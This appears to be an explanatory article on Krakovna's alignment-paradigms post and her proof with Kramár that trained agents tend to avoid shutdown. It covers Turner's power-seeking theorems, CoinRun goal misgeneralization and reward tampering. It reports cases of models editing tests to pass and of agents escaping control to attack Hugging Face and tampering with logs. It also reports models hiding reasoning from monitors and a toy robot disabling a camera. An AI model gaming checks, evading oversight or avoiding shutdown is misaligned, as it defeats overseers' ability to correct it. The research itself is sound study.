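# Victoria Krakovna's posts on alignment paradigms and on power-seeking in trained agents

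## Background: the posts, reinforcement learning and Turner's theorems

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do. On 2 June 2022 Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted "Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers", an overview of research on this problem. One topic it covers is power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to prefer states that leave it more options or more influence. Avoiding shutdown is a special case, since a switched-off system has no options left. On 28 February 2023 she posted a mathematical argument about shutdown avoidance, written with her DeepMind colleague János Kramár. The paper version, Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 13 April.

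Victoria Krakovna wrote her doctoral thesis in statistics and machine learning at Harvard, on building interpretable models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*. She co-founded that institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and sits on its board. She is a member of DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team. She lists power-seeking incentives among her past topics on MATS's *Victoria Krakovna*, her page on the site of a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. Her current topics are AI control and deceptive alignment, in which a system hides that its goals differ from its designers' goals.

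### Reinforcement learning

The 2023 argument is about agents trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the system to act in ways that bring more reward. The theory describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes some action, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. In a board game, a state would be a position and an action would be a move.

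A reward function gives a number to each state. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies, the theory adds up the rewards along the way, but it shrinks the later ones. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its return is

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

where r is the reward function and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest expected return from every state. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, every reward function has at least one.

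The discount factor γ determines how much the agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An optimal agent choosing between a single reward of 5 now and a reward of 1 at every step forever takes the single reward if γ is 0.5 and the repeated reward if γ is 0.9. A high discount factor therefore makes states where the agent can keep collecting reward very valuable, and much of the mathematics of shutdown depends on this.

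### CoinRun: a learned goal that differs from the trained one

The reward function that designers choose for training does not settle what the trained agent will pursue. The standard illustration is CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and crossed the level competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

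The training rewards were correct, but they could not distinguish "get the coin" from "move right", because both goals earn the same reward on every training level. "Go to the tall wall" also fits the training levels, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour "move right" over it as an explanation of the agents' behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but gets low reward because it appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The team produced the same failure in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the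 cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce, still gathered keys first in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

Measuring how completely the CoinRun agent ignores the coin is harder than it looks in the videos, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

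The failure is also fairly easy to prevent in this game if the designers know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. Shah, Varma and colleagues, including Krakovna, repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. So the goal an agent learns depends on the data. The designers knew which feature of the data had misled the agent in CoinRun, but they may not know this in a more complicated environment.

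### Instrumental convergence and Turner's first theorems

Running past a coin is harmless. An unintended goal becomes a safety problem if it leads the agent to resist correction, and one old argument suggests that very different goals would do so. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those aims, and he called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are the usual examples. (The step from "useful for many goals" to "pursued by many agents" is open to dispute, as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues.)

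Bostrom's argument was informal. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, set out to find a version that one could prove. The result was a paper by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached its published form at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. It begins with a definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take a state s and draw a reward function R at random from some distribution. Work out the best return an agent could get from s under R, written V*(s), and subtract R(s), the reward for already being there, over which the agent has no control. Then average over all the draws:

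POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the distribution gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay in its current state or move permanently to one other, it will settle in the state with the higher reward, so the current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Power increases with the number of states where the agent can settle. An action is power-seeking relative to another if it leads to states with more power on average.

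Turner and colleagues prove that, of two actions, the one that leaves more futures open tends to be optimal and tends to be power-seeking if two conditions hold. First, the futures open after that action must contain a copy of those open after the other, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Second, the agent must have no other way into either set. A further theorem covers agents that maximize average reward per step, the limiting case of perfect patience. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. A shutdown state is one such state, so for most reward functions their optimal policies avoid it. In the paper's example, Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost. Going left ends the game at once, while going right leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most ways of assigning rewards to endings make it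 optimal to go right, although hardly any of these assignments resemble the game's real score.

To give "tends to" and "most" a precise meaning, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, reassign its values to different states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make each action optimal. They do not claim that a reward function picked from the real world will probably favour survival.

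The claim that optimal agents seek power is also not a tautology. In a small counterexample in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But with random rewards and a discount factor close to 1, north is optimal only a third of the time. The northern state gives access to one extra place to settle, but going through it is a longer route to everything else.

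### Orbits and retargetability

The 2021 theorems cover only optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality assumption and asked what a decision rule needs for the counting argument to work. Krakovna and Kramár use the paper's definitions.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by reassigning its values to different states. With three states, the orbit has six members if the rewards are all different and three if two are equal. When only certain reward functions are under consideration, the orbit includes only the reassignments in that set.

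Let X and Y be two sets of outcomes, and let a decision rule give a probability of choosing each, depending on the reward function. The rule chooses Y over X for an n-fold majority if, in every orbit, Y is more probable under at least n times as many reward functions as X is. Ties count for neither side. Y is therefore more probable under at least n/(n + 1) of the untied reward functions in each orbit, which is two thirds when n is 2.

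A rule is retargetable from X to Y if permuting the rewards can switch its choice from X to Y. In the simple case one permutation does this for every reward function that favours X. For the stronger, n-fold version, Turner and Tadepalli require n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns any reward function that favours X into one that favours Y.
2. The new reward function is still in the permitted set.
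3. Different permutations never produce the same new reward function, even when they start from different old ones.

Their central theorem is that a rule that is n-fold retargetable from X to Y chooses Y for at least n times as many reward functions as it chooses X. The proof is by counting. Each reward function that favours X yields n that favour Y, and the third condition ensures that none of these is counted twice.

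### Six ways to assign three rewards

The following example is modelled on Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example and is small enough to check by hand. An agent can shut down, which takes it to state T, or stay on and go to state A or state B. Each state is one step away, and the agent stays in the one it enters forever, collecting that state's reward at every step. The rewards of the three states are 2, 1 and 0, in some order. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 2 per step is worth 18 from the starting point, a reward of 1 is worth 9 and a reward of 0 is worth nothing, so an optimal agent goes to the state with reward 2.

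| Reward of T | Reward of A | Reward of B | Optimal choice | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | shut down | first starting assignment |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | stay on, go to A | swap T and A in 2, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | stay on, go to B | swap T and B in 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | shut down | second starting assignment |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | stay on, go to A | swap T and A in 2, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | stay on, go to B | swap T and B in 2, 0, 1 |

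Two assignments make shutdown optimal and four make staying on optimal. Swapping the rewards of T and A in the two shutdown assignments produces two of the four, and swapping the rewards of T and B produces the other two. These pairs don't overlap, because the first swap always moves the 2 to A and the second always moves it to B. The optimal rule is therefore twofold retargetable from {T} to {A, B}, and the theorem gives the two-to-one majority in the table.

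The result depends on how many alternatives there are to shutdown, not on the particular rewards. With rewards of 5, 0 and 0, the orbit shrinks to three members, and staying on is still optimal in two of them. With nine states like A and B instead of two, nine swaps are available, and at least 90% of the untied assignments in every orbit make it optimal to stay on. The 2022 paper proves that larger sets of options produce stronger tendencies of this kind, which the 2021 paper had only conjectured.

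### Decision rules that are not optimal

The same counting works for agents that do not maximize anything. The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers, besides optimal choice, the following rules:

- picking at random among the optimal outcomes
- anti-rational choice, which picks the worst outcome
- Boltzmann choice, in which better outcomes are exponentially more probable
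- drawing k outcomes at random and taking the best
- satisficing, which picks at random among outcomes above some threshold
- quantilizing, which picks at random from a top fraction of the outcomes

More generally, when the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, the result holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

In the three-state example, an anti-rational agent shuts down only when T has a reward of 0, which again happens in two of the six assignments. A Boltzmann agent at temperature 1 (the temperature sets how random its choices are) shuts down with a probability of about 67% when T has 2, 24% when it has 1 and 9% when it has 0, so shutdown is the likelier choice only in the two assignments where T has 2. The satisficer is a weaker case. If it accepts any reward of at least 1, it always stays on when T has 0, but in the other four assignments,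 which make up most of the orbit, it is equally likely to shut down or stay on. The theorem still holds because no assignment favours shutdown.

The theorem doesn't cover some rules. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" rule that picks the same option whatever the rewards are, so permuting the rewards never changes its choice.

Training can also serve as the decision rule, taking a reward function as input and producing a trained policy. Turner and Tadepalli analyze this case, partly by informal argument, using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave that room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to the rest of the level. Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms but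 stays in the first because the key there is worth more than a sword further on. Swapping the two rewards will make it leave to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can be applied to many different tasks. If that is right, the tendency to keep options open should grow with capability. They present this as speculation, and it is a plausible extrapolation from a few worked cases.

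### What the counting leaves out

Each of the six assignments counts once in the table. But a designer who wanted the agent to shut down would put the 2 on T, and the four other assignments that favour staying on would then not matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that does not encourage power-seeking of a bad kind. The 2022 paper relaxes the assumption of optimality but still counts permutations, regardless of how likely a training process is to produce them. Turner later became much more critical, and in May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

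Krakovna and Kramár start from this gap. They write that the goals an agent learns are not random picks from the set of all possible rewards, because training shapes them to reflect what the designers prefer. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal still took it to the coin on every training level, and very few of the possible ways to assign rewards to the game's states would have led it there each time.

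## The 2022 post: components and enablers of alignment

Krakovna starts from three versions of a system's objective. The ideal specification is the objective the designers have in mind. The design specification is the objective they implement, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. An alignment problem exists when the revealed specification doesn't match the ideal one.

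The mismatch can arise in two places. Outer alignment means that the design specification matches the ideal specification. Inner alignment means that the revealed specification matches the design specification. Krakovna's example of an outer failure is a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to follow the racetrack and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way, but the boat got more reward by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The fault lay in the reward function, which favoured this behaviour. CoinRun is an example of an inner failure, because the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal.

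Krakovna describes research on alignment components as work to close these two gaps. Alignment enablers are lines of research that make the components easier to get right.

### Components

Designers can only reward good work if they recognize it, which gets harder as the work becomes more advanced. Krakovna considers scalable oversight the most promising class of approaches to outer alignment. These approaches extend human judgment to tasks that people find hard to evaluate. A foundational proposal is iterated distillation and amplification. A model first learns to imitate a person's judgments (distillation). The person then makes harder judgments with the model's help (amplification), and a new model learns to imitate the two together. Repeating this could in principle extend human judgment to any domain, as long as the person can break each task into parts that the models can handle.

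In safety via debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge hears about errors that a person working alone would miss. The method assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood.

Eliciting latent knowledge, a research agenda of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), aims to get a model to tell people honestly what it knows. ARC wants the part of the model that answers questions, called the reporter, to translate the model's own picture of the world into human concepts. But a reporter that only predicts what would convince a human gives the same answers as an honest one wherever the human can check them. ARC's researchers work on this problem as a game in which a builder proposes a solution and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. They think the problem may be solvable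 without first defining honesty or agency. Krakovna was "somewhat pessimistic" about that.

Better oversight still leaves the inner gap, since several goals may fit the same feedback, as in CoinRun. Krakovna suggests using more varied training data, or having the system keep track of all the goals that fit its training. In reply to a reader, she explained that such a system could notice when those goals conflict in a new situation and, for example, defer to a human. A CoinRun agent built this way would ask for guidance when it saw the coin behind it, because "get the coin" and "move right" would require different actions. It was unclear how to combine the goals in general.

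Krakovna is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment. Interpretability tools might detect the deception, and an opponent in a debate might point it out. She also discusses learned optimization, in which training produces a system that explicitly searches for good actions, possibly to pursue its own objective. In 2022 she called this hypothetical for AI systems but likely to arise at some point, by analogy with evolution, which produced humans who plan for goals other than reproduction.

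### Enablers

The first enabler is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. In one vision model, researchers found a neuron that detects cars by combining the outputs of neurons that detect windows at the top of the image and wheels at the bottom. In language models they found induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. Other researchers changed a small set of a GPT model's weights to replace one fact with a false one, and the change carried over to other contexts. Krakovna took this as evidence that models store knowledge locally, which would make it easier to find, but it doesn't show that they store goals locally too.

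The second enabler is the study of bad incentives that systems are likely to have by default. Krakovna links two of these to outer alignment. Specification gaming means exploiting flaws in the design specification, as the boat did. Systems can also exploit flaws in human feedback. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping the ball. Side effects come from what the designers leave out. If the reward function doesn't cover a vase in the robot's path, the robot has no incentive to avoid the vase and will knock it over to save time. Researchers have proposed measures of a system's impact on its environment that designers could use to penalize such damage.

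Krakovna links the other two incentives, reward tampering and power-seeking, to inner alignment. Reward tampering means corrupting the channel that communicates the reward. In her example, a simple grid game, the word "reward" starts next to a diamond. The agent can earn more by pushing the word next to a rock, because the game has more rocks than diamonds. Even a correct reward function gives no protection here, since the agent can change which objects the function rewards. For power-seeking, Krakovna cites Turner's theorems.

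The third enabler, foundations, covers basic questions about agents. One line of work uses models of cause and effect to define agency and work out which parts of its surroundings an agent has an incentive to influence. Another is about embedded agents, which are part of the environment they act on. A chess program affects the game only through its moves, but a more general system could act on the computer that runs it, and theories that put the agent outside its environment don't cover that case. A third line of work is about whether all capable learners arrive at similar concepts. If they do, advanced systems will probably have human-like concepts, which will make it easier for people to interpret these systems and explain goals to them.

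### Cases that do not fit the division

The components overlap. Debate provides better feedback and can also expose a deceptive model, and a solution to eliciting latent knowledge would do both too. Which component they belong to depends on what counts as good feedback. Uncovering a system's hidden motives is an inner alignment problem if designers reward any good output, but it becomes part of outer alignment if they want to reward only good outputs produced for good reasons.

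Some failures are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Suppose a company trains an AI to write changes to a program and rewards it when a human reviewer approves them. During training, the reviewers judge every change correctly. After deployment, the AI forces them to approve useless changes. This is an inner failure if the design specification was "write changes that are useful in the reviewer's judgment", but an outer failure if it was "get the reviewer's approval". The training data are the same in both cases. CoinRun avoids the problem because a line of code determines the reward for every possible level.

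*Outer vs inner misalignment* defines the two kinds of failure by their causes. An outer failure comes mainly from incorrect training rewards, and an inner failure comes mainly from inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The coercive programmer is an inner failure on this definition. Many real failures will have both causes, though, and classifying them requires judging which cause contributed more.

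Alexander Turner rejects the strategy behind the division into outer and inner alignment, which is to write down what people want almost perfectly and then get the AI to care only about that. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, he argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. The criticism applies to outer and inner alignment as a plan, so the terms can still describe what went wrong with the boat and in CoinRun.

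Ordinary robustness failures, where a system breaks down in new conditions, also fall between the design and revealed specifications, but Krakovna sets them aside in one sentence because she expects them to matter less for advanced systems. That is reasonable for errors that come from incompetence, which should become rarer as systems improve, but it gives no reason to worry less about goal misgeneralization, where the system remains competent.

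### How the two causes lead to power-seeking

In November 2022 Krakovna and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team published "Clarifying AI X-risk", which sorts published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It replaces the outer and inner labels with specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. A failure counts as specification gaming if any of the actual training feedback was bad, meaning it did not reward exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The team acknowledges as a drawback that one bad piece of feedback among a huge number is enough for the label, even if it made no difference.

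Five of the accounts combine both causes and end in misaligned power-seeking, as does the team's own. It describes the route the team thinks most likely if a catastrophe happens, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. In this account, developers fine-tune a large model on human ratings. Some ratings reward the wrong thing, and the model also generalizes wrongly from the correct ones. The model starts planning towards a goal its designers did not intend, and more power would help it reach that goal. Because the model understands that it is in training, it hides the goal, and interpretability methods are too weak to reveal it.

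Google DeepMind's *AGI safety course workbook* gives a toy example of such planning. A program considers every possible plan, predicts the consequences, scores them and carries out the plan with the highest score. The designers want a robot to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives a point for every box it pushes in. They install a security camera as a precaution. If someone watching the camera feed would stop the robot after the first box, the highest-scoring plan includes disabling the camera.

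A reader objected that the team's story includes steps that aren't necessary for a disaster, because training on human ratings already rewards outputs that fool the raters, even if the system has no plan to gain power. One author replied with a personal guess that catastrophes involving explicit deception were about 20 times as likely as those without it. The author added that deception gives researchers something to work on, because if the system "knows" it is acting against its designers' wishes, researchers can try to extract that knowledge. The second point is a good reason to study deception, but it is not evidence that deception is the more likely route to catastrophe.

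The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* notes that Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% or somewhat more, has little discussion of whether capable planning systems would seek power by default. The review also notes, in discussing an account by Paul Christiano, that there was limited evidence of power-seeking emerging in machine-learning systems.

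Later experiments support the link from bad feedback to wider misbehaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat for reward in training. These models also became much more prone to deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, for reasons that are poorly understood. This suggests that the effect of a bad reward depends partly on the context in which the model receives it.

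### Reward tampering and learned optimization since 2022

Krakovna wrote in 2022 that reward tampering was "not yet an issue for present-day AI systems", but that is no longer true. Coding agents now work on computers where the tests that score them may be ordinary files they can edit. An agent that hard-codes the expected answers is gaming the specification, while an agent that rewrites the test is tampering with the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model tampered with its reward during reinforcement learning by replacing the checks in its test function with print statements, so that the test always passed. The experimenters had deliberately left the test editable and warn that this is not typical of production systems. But Rogero also quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which they planned to make a verification function always return "true".

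If developers restrict access to the tests, capable agents may look for a way around the restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Krakovna describes a thousand agents coordinating on an improvised message board to find out how their grader worked. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an independent investigation, reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs. They had found a shortcut and were trying to avoid being disqualified for it by a possible second check. OpenAI later explained that its grader had no such check (iTnews, *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*), so the agents gained nothing.

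This was an attempt to defeat an evaluation, and an evaluation score is not necessarily a training reward. At OpenAI, however, the distinction was slight. Rogero reports that the company's models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months while the company kept training them. Cheating can also start in a group without outside prompting. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a swarm of DeepMind agents working on mathematics problems in which one agent found an exploit in the evaluation system. Cheating emerged, and other agents later challenged it.

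Krakovna also expected specification gaming to get worse as systems became more capable. Rogero finds that the exploits have become more sophisticated, but the evidence on their frequency is mixed. In two comparisons, more capable models cheated more, with an exception in each for one developer's models. In a third, they cheated less.

The evidence on learned optimization is less direct. Models now write out possible exploits, compare them and choose one, which looks like a search for good actions. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model conflicting beliefs about what people wanted and what its grader would reward. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. So training can produce systems that plan and that put a score above their users' wishes. These results don't settle whether the systems' internal workings include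 a distinct search algorithm with a stable objective, as the 2022 definition requires.

### Later versions of the map

Krakovna kept the division into components and enablers but changed what went into it. The abstract for a later talk at the University of Maryland gives reward design and generalization as examples of components. These are two tasks: choosing the feedback, and making sure that the system also behaves well in situations the feedback didn't cover. Using these terms doesn't require assigning each failure to one of the two. The abstract also adds to the goal of alignment that systems should "not knowingly act against our interests". The abstract for another talk, Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment*, makes the same addition but keeps the terms outer and inner alignment.

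The word "knowingly" fits the recent evidence. Rogero cites a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which explaining the ideal specification more clearly did not reduce cheating. Cheating occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended.

Krakovna was a core contributor to Google DeepMind's fuller plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). The paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, where "knowingly" is broad enough to include instinctive biases that a model has learned. Harm that a system causes without realizing it counts as a mistake. The paper leaves mistakes out of scope because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should greatly reduce them. This is close to how the 2022 post treats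 robustness, but the paper adds a reason.

Much of the 2022 post's breakdown reappears in the plan's first line of defence, which is to train an aligned model. Developers use AI to improve their oversight, use that oversight to guide the model's behaviour, and work out which situations the training has to cover. Interpretability is still an enabler. The plan adds uncertainty, which the 2022 post discussed under inner alignment, and safer design patterns. Shah and colleagues do not name foundations as an enabler in their outline. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current training over theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time.

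The largest addition is a second line of defence in case efforts to align the system fail. Shah and colleagues propose treating the AI as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. The 2022 post has no counterpart, because its components are all ways of making the system aligned. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, also includes stress tests of alignment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

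A developer whose monitor catches a model misbehaving will be tempted to train the model until the monitor stops raising alarms. Shah and colleagues warn that this could teach the model to hide the behaviour. Rogero cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to disguise that reasoning while continuing to cheat.

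## Krakovna and Kramár's proof that trained agents avoid shutdown

In their 2023 argument, Krakovna and Kramár apply Turner's counting method only to the goals that fit what the agent did in training. They consider how many of these goals favour avoiding shutdown in a situation the agent has never met.

### Probable and predictive

The words "probable" and "predictive" in the paper's title come from Rohin Shah, a colleague of Krakovna and Kramár at DeepMind. Arguments about AI risk often start from the claim that a system has an objective and infer what it will do in new situations. Shah proposed two criteria for any definition of "objective" used in such arguments. A definition is probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is predictive if someone can predict significant aspects of a system's behaviour in new situations from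 knowing that it has such an objective and how it behaved on a limited set of training data.

Shah tried several definitions of an objective and found none that met both criteria. One definition is a mechanism inside the network that scores outcomes and determines every choice. Knowing this objective would allow predictions, but Shah saw no strong argument that trained networks will contain such a mechanism. A weaker definition is any function that the agent's behaviour maximizes on the training data. It is much easier to argue that trained systems have objectives in this sense, but many functions fit the same training behaviour and lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as "get the coin" and "move right" do in CoinRun.

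Krakovna and Kramár adopt the weaker definition and look for a property shared by most functions that fit the training data. An observer can't tell from that data which of these goals an agent has learned. But if most of them make avoiding shutdown optimal in some new situation, the observer can predict that the agent will probably do so.

### The training-compatible goal set

The proof divides the environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in all the visited states are optimal. Krakovna and Kramár describe a goal as the agent's internal representation of outcomes it favours and disfavours, and for simplicity they treat it as a reward function. This function may differ from the one the designers used in training.

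Suppose an agent in training chooses between two states, C and D, and stays forever in the one it enters. It learns to enter C. After training, it faces a choice among the states T, A and B from the earlier example, none of which it has visited. There are 120 ways to distribute five different rewards over these five states. The agent's behaviour in training rules out the 60 that give D more than C, and the other 60 are training-compatible. With the rewards of C and D fixed, the remaining three rewards can go to T, A and B in six orders.

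The same reasoning applies in general. The rewards of unvisited states did not affect the rewards the agent received in training, so permuting them among those states produces another member of the training-compatible goal set. This lets Krakovna and Kramár use Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem, which also holds for a restricted set of reward functions.

This step requires that the agent cannot get from any training state to the unvisited states whose rewards are being permuted, a condition the paper doesn't spell out. Suppose the unvisited states lie behind a door in a training level that the agent never opened. Moving a large reward there could make opening the door optimal. The new reward function would then conflict with the agent's behaviour in training and would fall outside the set. CoinRun meets the condition because the agent cannot move the coin on a training level.

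### The shutdown setting

The agent is in a state that it did not visit in training. One action always leads to a terminal state, T, where the agent is shut down, and all its other actions lead elsewhere. In training, the agent also did not visit T or any other state it can reach from here. Every state has a reward of zero or more.

When the agent enters T, it receives T's reward once, and then nothing more happens. It may receive the rewards of other states repeatedly. A state is recurrent if some policy is certain to return to it. Examples are a room where the agent can stay and a charging dock it can keep returning to.

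### The proof

Let S be a recurrent state that the agent can reach. Krakovna and Kramár first show that a single policy can take the agent to S and then keep returning it there. This needs an argument because a policy assigns one action to each state, regardless of what the agent did before. They combine a policy that gets to S from the new state with one that returns to S. The agent follows the first until it enters the region from which the second is certain to reach S, and follows the second from then on.

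The expected discounted visit count, V, adds up the agent's visits to S, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. A visit at the first step therefore counts as 1. Shutdown has a count of exactly 1, because the agent enters T only once, at the first step. As γ approaches 1, the weights do too, and V approaches the unweighted number of visits, which is infinite. So V exceeds 1 whenever γ is above some threshold, which depends on how soon and how often the agent can visit S.

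Now suppose that γ is above the threshold and that shutdown is strictly better than every alternative. Shutting down is worth γ r(T), where r(T) is the reward of T. Going to S and returning there is worth at least γ V r(S). It may be worth more, because the agent may collect rewards in other states on the way, and none of these are negative. Since shutdown is better,

r(T) > V r(S) ≥ r(S)

so T has a higher reward than S. Swap the two rewards and leave the rest alone. S now has the higher reward, and the agent can collect it repeatedly. Going to S is worth at least γ V r(T), while shutting down is worth only γ r(S). Because V is greater than 1 and r(T) is greater than r(S),

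γ V r(T) > γ r(T) > γ r(S)

and shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap has reversed the agent's choice without affecting its behaviour in training.

Suppose n of the reachable recurrent states have a visit count above 1. Each provides one swap, so every goal that favours shutdown yields n goals that favour avoiding it. No goal is counted twice, because T has a higher reward than any of the n states before a swap, and the state that receives this reward identifies the swap. By the counting theorem, each orbit inside the training-compatible set has at least n times as many goals that favour avoiding shutdown as goals that favour shutdown, so the share that favours avoiding it is at least n/(n + 1).

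This share leaves out goals under which the agent is equally likely to shut down or not. For example, the agent may have learned a goal that gives no reward to any state it can reach from the new state. Shutdown is then as good as any alternative, and swapping their rewards changes nothing because both are zero. Krakovna and Kramár state their result for any optimal policy that chooses shutdown, which would include this case, but their strict inequalities hold in general only if shutdown is strictly optimal.

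### How many states count

The visit count is easy to calculate if the agent can stay in S once it gets there. If S is d steps away, the agent is there at step d and at every later step, so

V = γᵈ⁻¹ + γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + … = γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ)

Suppose the new state gives access to three states of this kind, at distances of 1, 2 and 5 steps.

| Distance | V when γ = 0.6 | V when γ = 0.9 | V exceeds 1 when γ is above |
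|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 1.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 5 steps | 0.32 | 6.56 | about 0.72 |

With γ at 0.6, only the two nearer states have a visit count above 1, so n is 2 and avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least two thirds of the untied goals. With γ at 0.9, all three states have a visit count above 1, so n is 3 and the share rises to at least three quarters. The farthest state doesn't qualify at 0.6 because its reward arrives too late. For example, if T has a reward of 2, the farthest state has a reward of 1.9 and the other two have none, shutdown is optimal at 0.6, and it remains optimal after T and the farthest state swap rewards.

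A state counts for less if the agent visits it only occasionally. If the agent first reaches a charging dock after five steps and then returns every ten steps, the visit count at a γ of 0.9 is 0.6561/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or just over 1. If the dock were one step farther, the count would be about 0.91 and the swap would no longer be guaranteed to work.

The bound gets stronger with more suitable states. With 99 of them, at least 99% of the untied goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that adding recurrent states can make the share of goals that favour shutdown arbitrarily small.

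### The three-state example again

In the earlier example, T, A and B all gave a reward at every step. Now T gives its reward only once, while A and B are still one step away and still give theirs at every step. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.9 in T and 9 in A or B. If no rewards are negative, shutdown is therefore optimal only if T's reward is at least ten times the higher of the other two. A and B each have a visit count of 10, so n is 2 and the bound is two thirds.

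| Rewards | Possible assignments | Avoiding shutdown is better | Shutdown is better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
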